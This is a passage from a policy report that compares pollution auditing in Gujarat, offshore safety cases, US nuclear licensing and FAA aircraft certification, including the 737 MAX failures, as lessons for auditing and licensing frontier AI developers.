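| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of dust readings were over the limit, but the repeat measurements found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings, and the new system cut that by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as the 39% in the table shows.

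About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the control plants. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The reduction came mainly from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The size of the effect depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were probably genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

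The experiment introduced the four features together, so it can't isolate the effect of each one. But some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at their other plants, so better auditors don't explain the difference. Reports were already higher in the first year, before accuracy affected anyone's pay. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at the assigned plants rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, interrupting a downward trend. The bonus probably had an effect of its own, though a change over time is weaker evidence than random assignment.

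Duflo and colleagues argue that the features also depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants could choose their auditors, auditors would still win business through a reputation for leniency.

The regulator's power to punish probably mattered as well. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten, so an honest report could seriously hurt a plant.

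The results are a problem for research that relies on companies' own figures. In Gujarat, reported pollution rose while actual pollution fell, so anyone who saw only the reports would have concluded that the reform had failed.

AI developers currently have much of the influence over auditors that Gujarat's plants had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers typically negotiate a separate contract with each outside assessor, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. It recommends standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. The Gujarat experiment supports all of these recommendations. But its repeat measurements worked because a technician could go back to the same chimney and measure the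 dust again. No instrument measures the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. A second team could confirm a developer's reported test results even if both teams were running the wrong tests.

### The offshore safety case

Britain's offshore oil industry has a stronger check because a company can't operate until a regulator accepts its reasoning. The system goes back to Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform where leaking gas exploded in July 1988 and 167 people died. A government inspector had visited shortly before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that such inspections were superficial and revealed little about how well the operator managed its major hazards. The inspector did not depend on the operator for business, so independence alone had not been enough.

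Cullen's 1990 report led to 1992 regulations that require a safety case for every installation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The operator writes it because it knows the platform best. The safety case must identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, describe the controls, and show that the operator has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. That means taking further precautions unless their cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The Health and Safety Executive, which took over from the energy ministry as regulator, then examines the argument and can send it back. The operator must submit a revised case before making major changes.

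Much of this resembles due diligence, except that the platform stays shut if the operator's argument doesn't convince the regulator. Even after the regulator accepts the argument, the operator, not the regulator, is answerable if the platform turns out to be dangerous.

British waters have had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since, but this is limited evidence that safety cases work. If the old system would have produced one such disaster every 25 years on average, and safety cases had no effect, the chance of seeing none in the 33 years from 1993 to 2026 would still be e^(−33/25), or about 27%.

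Smaller gas and oil leaks are common enough to count, and operators have reported fewer of them over the decades. But systematic reporting began only in late 1992, also as a result of Cullen's inquiry, so there is no comparable record from before the reform. North Sea production has also fallen steeply since its peak around 1999. The safety case arrived together with a new regulator and new emergency valves on pipelines, and it applied to every platform, so there is no comparison group. The safety case may well have worked, and its engineering logic is sound, but we can't tell from the accident record how much of the improvement came from the requirement to win acceptance.

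Reviewers can also accept a poor safety case. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case had missed serious fire hazards and that the people involved had assumed from the start that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. The ministry's own forces were already flying the Nimrod, so rejecting the safety case would have meant questioning its own operations.

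## How nuclear plants are licensed

Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed American nuclear reactors, a conflict of interest like the one behind the Nimrod's safety case. Congress then gave licensing to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). No company may build or run a commercial power reactor in the United States without the NRC's approval.

### From application to operation

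A company can get that approval in two steps. It first applies for a construction permit and submits a preliminary safety analysis report, which describes the site, the reactor, the possible accidents and the systems for controlling them. NRC engineers check the report against a published review plan, question the company, repeat some of its calculations and write up their conclusions. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, has traditionally reviewed applications too. When the plant is nearly complete, the company submits a final safety analysis report and applies for an operating licence.

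Licensing construction and operation separately can leave a company with a finished plant that it can't use. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost more than $5 billion but never went into commercial operation, largely because the local and state governments refused to take part in planning an evacuation. Since 1989 companies have been able to apply instead for a combined licence that covers both stages. The plant must still pass an agreed list of inspections and tests before the company loads fuel.

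The Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing on a construction permit even if nobody objects. People who live nearby can also force a contested hearing, but only on a specific objection that the NRC's judges agree to consider.

Once a plant is running, NRC inspectors work there permanently and specialist teams visit. The NRC can fine the company, order changes or close the plant. In March 1987 it shut down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. It was less firm in 2001 with Davis-Besse in Ohio. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the reactor by the end of the year so that workers could look for cracks, but after the owner objected, they let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general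 concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner expense.

### "Reasonable assurance of adequate protection"

Before it grants a licence, the NRC must find "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety. Congress never defined adequate protection, and the NRC has never quantified it. In practice, the NRC presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it meets all the regulations. "Reasonable assurance" doesn't require certainty, but the applicant bears the burden of proof.

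A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. The agency may weigh costs and benefits only for improvements beyond that level. Human-rights due diligence has no equivalent minimum, because a company may always weigh a measure against its other priorities.

### Two kinds of evidence

The older kind of evidence concerns design-basis accidents, specific accidents that a plant must be able to survive. For example, the company must assume that the largest cooling pipe breaks clean through, the plant loses outside electricity at the same moment, and one safety component fails. It must then show by calculation that the emergency cooling would keep the metal cladding around the fuel below about 1,200°C.

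Engineers combine this with defence in depth, which means several layers of protection, so that one failure does not release radiation. The cladding holds the fuel, a steel vessel and its pipes hold the cooling water, and a containment building surrounds both. Emergency plans protect people living nearby if all of these fail. The layers also give some protection against mistakes in the safety analysis.

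Design-basis analysis shows whether a plant would survive the listed accidents, but not how likely it is to suffer a worse one. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates that likelihood. Analysts draw an event tree, which starts with an event that could lead to an accident and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. They then multiply the probabilities along each path to estimate how likely it is.

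This small example uses invented numbers. A plant loses power from the grid once every 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, both generators fail 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. A steam-driven pump can then cool the reactor, but it fails 10% of the time and its controls run on batteries. When the pump works, the batteries have a 20% chance of running out before engineers restore power.

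| After the grid fails | Calculation | Frequency per year | Reactor core |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one generator works | 0.05 × 0.9975 | 0.049875 | Safe |
| Both generators fail, the pump works, power returns in time | 0.05 × 0.0025 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.00009 | Safe |
| Both generators fail, the pump works, power returns too late | 0.05 × 0.0025 × 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.0000225 | Damaged |
| Both generators and the pump fail | 0.05 × 0.0025 × 0.1 | 0.0000125 | Damaged |

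The frequencies of the two damaging sequences add up to 0.000035 a year, or about one accident in 29,000 years of reactor operation. A full assessment adds the results of many such trees, covering pipe breaks, fires, earthquakes and other events. Analysts take many of the failure rates from the operating records of pumps, valves and generators.

In 1975 the engineer Norman Rasmussen led the first large assessment of this kind for the US government. It found that small leaks and operator errors mattered more than the huge pipe break on which licensing had concentrated. Reviewers later criticised it for greatly understating its uncertainty, but the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania involved both a small leak and operator error. A valve stuck open, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment held and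 little radiation escaped.

### The safety goals and the accident record

In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals that define how much risk from reactors it considers acceptable. A reactor should add no more than 0.1% to either its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident or their risk of dying of cancer. Americans' risk of accidental death was then about 5 in 10,000 a year, so a reactor should add no more than 5 in 10 million a year to that risk.

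Calculating deaths requires assumptions about weather, evacuation and the effects of radiation, so the NRC also uses a simpler benchmark. Core damage should happen no more than about once in 10,000 reactor-years. (A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.) The goals and the benchmark guide the NRC's decisions but are not legal limits, and a plant can miss them and still provide adequate protection.

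The world has about 440 power reactors. At the benchmark rate of one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years, they would have 0.044 such events a year, or about one every 23 years.

The actual record is somewhat worse than the benchmark. Power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the benchmark implies two events. Three major accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, destroyed five reactor cores, three of them at Fukushima. That is one accident in about 6,700 reactor-years, or one destroyed core in 4,000. The count would be higher if it included a few partial meltdowns at early plants.

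The gap isn't strong evidence that the true rate is above the benchmark. If the expected number of accidents were two, three or more would happen by chance about 32% of the time. Five or more would happen only about 5% of the time, but reaching a count of five means treating three events caused by one tsunami as separate. The benchmark is also an American goal, and Chernobyl's Soviet design could not have obtained an American licence.

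The record can't show that reactors meet the benchmark either, and it is even less useful for checking claims about newer designs. Some designers calculate core-damage frequencies below one in a million reactor-years. At that rate, 440 reactors would average one such accident in about 2,300 years, so a regulator has to judge the calculation long before operating experience could test it.

### Britain's duty of reasonable effort

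Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation attaches 36 standard conditions to each site licence. Many are process-based rules that require the operator to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for matters such as training, maintenance and investigating incidents. But the regulator can also set points in construction or operation that the operator needs its consent to pass.

Like operators of offshore platforms, British nuclear operators must reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable. They may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The duty comes from a 1949 court case about a coal miner who died when an unsupported part of a mine roadway collapsed.

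Suppose a £5 million improvement would cut the annual chance of an accident that kills 100 people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Over 40 years it would prevent 100 × 0.00009 × 40 = 0.36 deaths on average. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £720,000, and the improvement would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if costs become grossly disproportionate only at ten times the benefit, the threshold is £7.2 million and the operator must make the improvement.

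This is an obligation of conduct, so a licensing system can be built around a standard of reasonable effort. Whereas due diligence leaves the company to decide whether its effort was reasonable, under licensing the regulator examines the company's argument before the plant starts, and in a prosecution the company has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. British guidance also treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public as intolerable, whatever it would cost to reduce.

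### What the models left out at Fukushima

The event tree above multiplies the failure rates of two generators, which is correct only if nothing can disable both at once. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off Fukushima Daiichi from the grid. A tsunami about 14 metres high then hit the plant, whose defences were designed for about 6 metres. It flooded most of the emergency generators, many of them in basements, along with electrical panels and batteries.

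If a flood like this hit the example plant once in 1,000 years and always destroyed the core, it would add 0.001 to the yearly frequency of core damage, making the total about thirty times higher. A calculation that left out the flood would be badly wrong even if everything else in it were right.

In 2008, engineers at Tepco, the plant's owner, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but the company put off building new defences while it sought further study. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the regulators and the industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear governance before the disaster.

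The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and faced a tsunami of about 13 metres, but it shut down safely. Its owner had built it almost 15 metres above the sea. The Japanese government had licensed both plants, so the difference came largely from the companies' own judgement.

### Peer pressure beside a licence

After the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies realized that an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against them all. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Its teams, which include staff from rival companies, spend about two weeks at each plant roughly every two years. INPO grades each plant and shares all the grades with the companies' chief executives at a private meeting. The industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

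Peer pressure achieved less in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme than in the nuclear industry. But Responsible Care's members graded themselves, while INPO sends experts to watch operators at work. Nuclear companies also had more to lose from one another's mistakes.

The NRC's power to close plants helped as well. INPO had criticised Peach Bottom for years without getting its owner to make adequate changes. After the NRC closed the plant in 1987, INPO sent the owner's board a damning report, and the company's top executives soon left. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO, treated the case as evidence that the industry's self-regulation depended on the government regulator behind it.

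Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year at a typical American plant in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably deserves some of the credit, but its effect is hard to isolate because every plant joined it and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, which may make operators more candid but prevents the public from checking either the plants or INPO.

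### Who pays after an accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets up a compensation system for nuclear accidents and caps the industry's liability. Each American plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If claims exceed that, every reactor operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments. With about 95 reactors, the total comes to roughly $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if that runs out, but has not committed to an amount.

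In return for the liability limit, operators give up their main legal defences after a serious accident, so victims don't have to prove negligence. The shared fund also gives each company a financial reason to care about safety at the others' plants, much as INPO does.

Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million. For Fukushima, the Japanese government expected by 2023 that compensation alone would reach ¥9.2 trillion, or around $60 billion. Kierans and colleagues point out that a cap on liability does not limit the harm itself. Above the $16 billion cap, an American operator would not bear the extra cost of a worse accident, so regulators must rely more on the licence to prevent one.

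### Delay, and the reforms of 2024 to 2026

Licensing can also do harm by keeping reactors from being built, since people may burn coal instead and die from the pollution. The ADVANCE Act (9 July 2024, according to the NRC) tells the agency to license efficiently and not to limit the benefits of nuclear energy unnecessarily. President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). It states that companies completed 133 reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but that only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The order blames the NRC for trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" regardless of the consequences.

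Those two reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, are weak evidence that licensing is the main obstacle. The NRC took about four years to grant their combined licence, and construction then took more than eleven. High building costs and slow growth in electricity demand also discouraged orders for decades. Still, four years is a long time, and preparing an application can be expensive. NuScale, a developer of small reactors, spent more than $500 million to get its first design certified.

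The order calls for a decision on any new reactor within 18 months and on extending an existing reactor's operation within a year. Caps on the hourly fees the NRC charges applicants are meant to enforce these deadlines. The NRC also had to finish rewriting its regulations by 23 November 2026. In March it said it was on target, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). Nuclear News' *Nuclear EOs* (2026) reported that by May the NRC had 33 rules in progress, compared with the usual three to six a year, and that its chairman, Ho Nieh, said some might be late.

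The most important rules are late. The table combines the NRC's announcements with the 1 September schedule in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

| Subject | Change | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory hearings | No specific environmental findings required | In force since 15 May |
| Government test reactors | Companies can use their data in commercial applications | Final rule announced 22 October |
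| Contested hearings | Most to finish in about a year, the simplest in six months | Final rule announced 30 October |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Reviews limited to novel or safety-significant issues | Direct final rule announced 12 November |
| Microreactors | A separate licensing route for very small reactors | Final rule due 26 January 2027 |
| Radiation protection | Revised rules, including on keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" | Final rule due 17 February 2027 |
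| Reactor licensing and siting | 17 sets of changes, from construction to licence renewal | Final rule due 26 February 2027 |

Separately from the order, the NRC completed a new licensing route for a wider range of reactor technologies in March 2026.

Some of these changes save time without obviously weakening the review. Contested hearings will start while NRC staff are still examining the application, instead of afterwards, but the standards for a licence will stay the same, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The final rule on test reactors is stricter than Trump's order that led to it. Trump wanted the NRC to look only at risks that the energy or defence department had not already addressed. Under the rule, companies must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements and explain how the commercial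 plant differs from the test reactor, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

Other changes remove a check. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes the advisory committee's new focus on "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies and other safety-significant issues. New designs deserve the most attention, but the reactors at Fukushima were a familiar type, and the fatal mistake concerned the site.

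The unfinished licensing rule would make larger changes. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), the rule would double licence renewals to 40 years and let companies start building parts of a plant that don't affect safety once the NRC has accepted the application for review. It would also allow reactors in more populated areas if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it. The proposal keeps the test of reasonable assurance of adequate protection, but that test has no numerical threshold, so the NRC can change how much evidence it demands without changing the legal wording.

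That makes the NRC's independence more important, and the White House now has more influence over it. Trump fired one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. A White House office also reviews the NRC's significant rules, which it historically did not do, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker* (2026). Nieh denies that the agency is rushing and says people have discussed the changes for a very long time. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a non-profit that supports nuclear power and many of the reforms, asked in the *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* for safeguards to preserve adequate protection. It also wants the NRC to publish the commissioners' votes and the staff advice they receive.

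## How aircraft are certified

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, approves aircraft in three stages because a factory may build thousands of copies of a single design, whereas a nuclear licence covers one plant on one site. The United States has licensed aircraft in some form since the Air Commerce Act of 1926.

### Three certificates

A type certificate covers the design. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on which regulations apply and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each one, by calculation, ground tests or test flights. A production certificate covers the factory, which must have a quality system that ensures its aircraft match the approved design. An airworthiness certificate covers one finished aircraft, which can't carry passengers without it.

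The FAA issues type, production and airworthiness certificates, although it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work. The type certificate matters most for catastrophic risk, because a design mistake is repeated in every aircraft built to that design. An inspector who compares a new aircraft with the approved design will find a missing bolt, but not a flaw in the design.

A manufacturer that modifies an old design can ask the FAA to amend the existing type certificate. Boeing's 737 received its certificate in 1967, and the newest version, the 737 MAX, still flies under an amended form of it. Amending a certificate lets the manufacturer avoid repeating work on parts that haven't changed, but it can also leave those parts under older safety rules.

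### Severity and permitted probability

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way to show that an aircraft's systems are safe enough. Engineers list the "failure conditions", such as the loss of every cockpit display, and classify each by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The class determines how often the failure is allowed to happen.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
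|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly reduced safety margins, discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly reduced safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The rules also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophic failure condition. This requirement doesn't apply to the lower classes, so a manufacturer that classifies a failure condition as major can use a design in which the failure of one component would cause it.

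Engineers calculate these very small probabilities by multiplying the probabilities of individual failures, much as nuclear analysts do in probabilistic risk assessment. Suppose an aircraft would crash only if two separate units both failed, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail during a one-hour flight is 0.00001 × 0.00001, or one in 10 billion. Nobody could observe a rate that low, but in one year a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours, would provide 300,000 hours of evidence on the individual units.

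One event could disable both units, as happened with Fukushima's generators, so the FAA wants separate studies of shared causes such as a fire, a bird strike or the same maintenance mistake on both.

### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out the figure in the 1960s and 1970s, starting with the supersonic airliner Concorde. The FAA's account has three steps:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour.
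2. Roughly a tenth of them resulted from the aircraft's systems. The rate for all system failures together should therefore be no higher than 10⁻⁷.
3. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions. Sharing 10⁻⁷ equally among them gives 10⁻⁹ each, or one in a billion.

Each of these numbers is a round estimate. A version of the calculation in the magazine Vertical starts from about four accidents per million hours and reaches the same target. The figure of 100 catastrophic failure conditions was chosen for convenience, because adding up the probability of every hazard on Concorde had proved impractical. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would average one system-related disaster per million hours, the same as the old rate for accidents from all causes.

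The FAA says the figures are not goals for the accident rate and that meeting them isn't enough if experience shows that a failure can occur. It has kept them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

### Why testing cannot confirm the figure

If a system fails at a constant rate of p per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−pT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than p, a tester needs enough failure-free hours to bring that chance down to 5%. Setting e^(−pT) = 0.05 gives T ≈ 3/p.

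Showing with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once per billion flight hours would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years, and a thousand aircraft would need about 340 years. If one failure occurred during the test, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

Real test programmes are far too short to demonstrate the target failure rate. The 737 MAX 7, a smaller version of the MAX, completed more than 1,000 hours of flight and ground tests before the FAA certified it in August 2026, according to Mexico Business News' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 for Commercial Flight*. Even 1,000 hours without a failure would support only the claim that the failure rate is below three in 1,000 hours, a limit three million times the target.

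Hardware engineers can get around the problem by multiplying measured failure rates, but software doesn't wear out like a pump. A software fault is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure when a particular input triggers it. NASA's Butler and Finelli examined two possible solutions in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

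The first approach is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. They tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% after six corrections. On the most favourable assumptions, reaching the reliability a flight-control system needs would mean removing 23 bugs, the last of which would take hundreds of thousands of years to appear.

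The second method is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Separate programmers can make related mistakes. An experiment can reveal shared failures in fairly unreliable software, but it can't rule them out in very reliable software, because they would be too rare to see.

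Butler and Finelli found one exception. A program that receives one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing if testers could run it on a new input every tenth of a second. This exception doesn't help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs every second. The estimate also assumes that testers can tell at once whether each answer is right.

Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, agreed with the general conclusion. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood described the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify as "relatively modest".

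### Judging software by how people made it

Regulators accept evidence about how a manufacturer developed complex aircraft software, rather than keeping such software out of aircraft. In its guidance, the FAA explains that exhaustive testing of complex systems is impossible or impractical, and allows "development assurance", a disciplined process for preventing and finding mistakes.

The main standard for software is DO-178C, which RTCA, an industry and government body, published in 2011. It requires a stricter process for software whose failure would be more severe. Software whose failure could be catastrophic has to meet 71 objectives, and for 30 of them someone other than the author must do the checking, while software whose failure would be minor has to meet 26.

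Developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Suppose a program lowers the nose if the wing is at too steep an angle and the flaps are up. At the strictest level, testers need one case in which both conditions are true, one in which only the angle condition is false, and one in which only the flap condition is false. Together, the three cases show that each condition affects the result by itself.

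Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit is the strictest numerical limit of any regime described so far, but nobody calculates whether software meets it. Software is instead certified under rules about the process used to develop it. The FAA still decides whether the evidence is good enough, so this is licensing rather than self-assessment.

Kierans and colleagues recommend the standard's documentation and outside checks as a model for frontier AI, and argue that these have helped aviation innovate by reducing uncertainty about liability. Levy and Perl (2026) report in *Bounding the Black Box* that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178, the family of standards that includes DO-178C.

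That record is impressive, but it covers only cases where software departed from its requirements. Under DO-178C, those requirements come from the wider safety assessment, so a program can pass every check and still be deadly if its requirements were wrong.

Tracing is also much harder for a neural network, because developers train its behaviour rather than write it line by line. Levy and Perl note that exact mathematical verification becomes unworkable beyond a few thousand neurons and propose statistical certification instead.

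### Delegation to manufacturers' employees

The FAA has never had enough staff to check everything itself. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that doing so would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress lets the agency delegate the work, and large manufacturers have units whose members make findings on the FAA's behalf. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit as "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA".

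The members know the aircraft better than most officials could, but Boeing pays them. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX, Boeing's unit had roughly 1,500 members and the FAA office overseeing it had about 45 staff. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of responding members perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Gujarat's auditors had a similar conflict of interest, although they worked for firms separate from the companies they audited.

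By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It wanted airlines' 737 pilots to be able to fly the new aircraft without simulator training, and promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if that training proved necessary.

The new engines were larger and sat further forward, so the nose tended to rise too easily in some manoeuvres. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle.

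At first MCAS worked only at high speed. It acted only when the wing's angle to the oncoming air and the g-force in a turn were both high, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the tail has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. MCAS now relied on one angle sensor, and it could act again after the pilots had corrected it.

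Boeing classified an unintended activation in normal flight as major and kept that classification after the redesign. The rules allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, and the ban on single failures does not apply to it. The classification assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within about four seconds. American accident investigators found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption moved the tail but left out the false stall and airspeed warnings that a broken sensor would also cause.

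Boeing had evidence that the assumption was wrong. According to a congressional investigation, in a 2012 simulator session one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic. At least four members of Boeing's delegated unit knew, and none told the FAA.

Boeing also did not send the FAA any certification documents detailing the 2016 redesign of MCAS. FAA test pilots knew of the redesign, but the US transport department's inspector general found that key FAA engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. Those officials had agreed, at the request of Boeing's chief technical pilot, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In January 2021, as part of a $2.5 billion settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. In 2022, a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud.

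On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave readings about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to switch off the tail's motor, and Boeing began work on a correction. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without the correction the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the fleet keep flying.

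On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from two MAX crashes to 346. The crew had switched off the motor that adjusts the horizontal stabilizer on the tail, but could not move the stabilizer by hand at the speed they were flying. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and many other countries had already done so.

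Judging from delivery dates, the fleet had flown roughly a million hours by then. Two crashes in that time is a rate about 2,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. Indonesian investigators also blamed maintenance and the crew's performance for the Lion Air crash, but the safety assessment should have allowed for ordinary mistakes by mechanics and pilots.

The MAX's software did what its requirements specified, so the MAX is not a counterexample to Levy and Perl's claim about DO-178. Boeing made the mistake earlier, when it classified the failure as less than catastrophic. A catastrophic classification would have ruled out relying on one sensor. The rest of the process depended on that classification, and the people best placed to correct it worked for Boeing.

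Delegation's contribution is harder to judge. If FAA officials had done the assessment themselves, they might have asked for the missing tests, but they would still have relied on Boeing for the data. The FAA itself also decided to keep the MAX flying after the first crash.

The licence did give the FAA a strong remedy once it chose to act. US airlines could not fly the MAX for 20 months, until Boeing had changed MCAS so that it compared two sensors, activated only once per event and left pilots enough control to overcome it. The FAA also required simulator training.

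### The 2020 reform

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must give the FAA details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, including how the system might fail. The FAA must review the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates approval of that feature. It must also approve each member of the units that do delegated work, and the law penalises managers who interfere with that work.

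The FAA's 2024 guidance implements part of the law. It recommends that manufacturers check with pilots and human-factors specialists whether a crew will notice a failure and respond in time, using a simulator if the situation is complex. But the FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew error. If the warnings are recognisable and the workload is reasonable, the analysis may assume that the crew will respond correctly. The billion-hour figure therefore still excludes crew error, a major source of risk, though manufacturers have to justify the omission better.

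Certification has become slower. Boeing applied for approval of the first MAX in 2012 and got it in 2017. The MAX 7 took from 2018 to August 2026, partly because of the pandemic and a problem with its engine anti-ice system. According to the FAA's *Statement on Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX-7* (2026), the agency performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors.

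Older aircraft must be upgraded too. An FAA (2025) notice to operators sets deadlines counted from the certification of the MAX 10, the largest version of the 737 MAX. Three years after that date, no one may fly any 737 MAX without the approved safety enhancements.

### Boeing's powers in 2025 and 2026

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of poor production quality. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not replaced four bolts. Nobody died, but the FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month.

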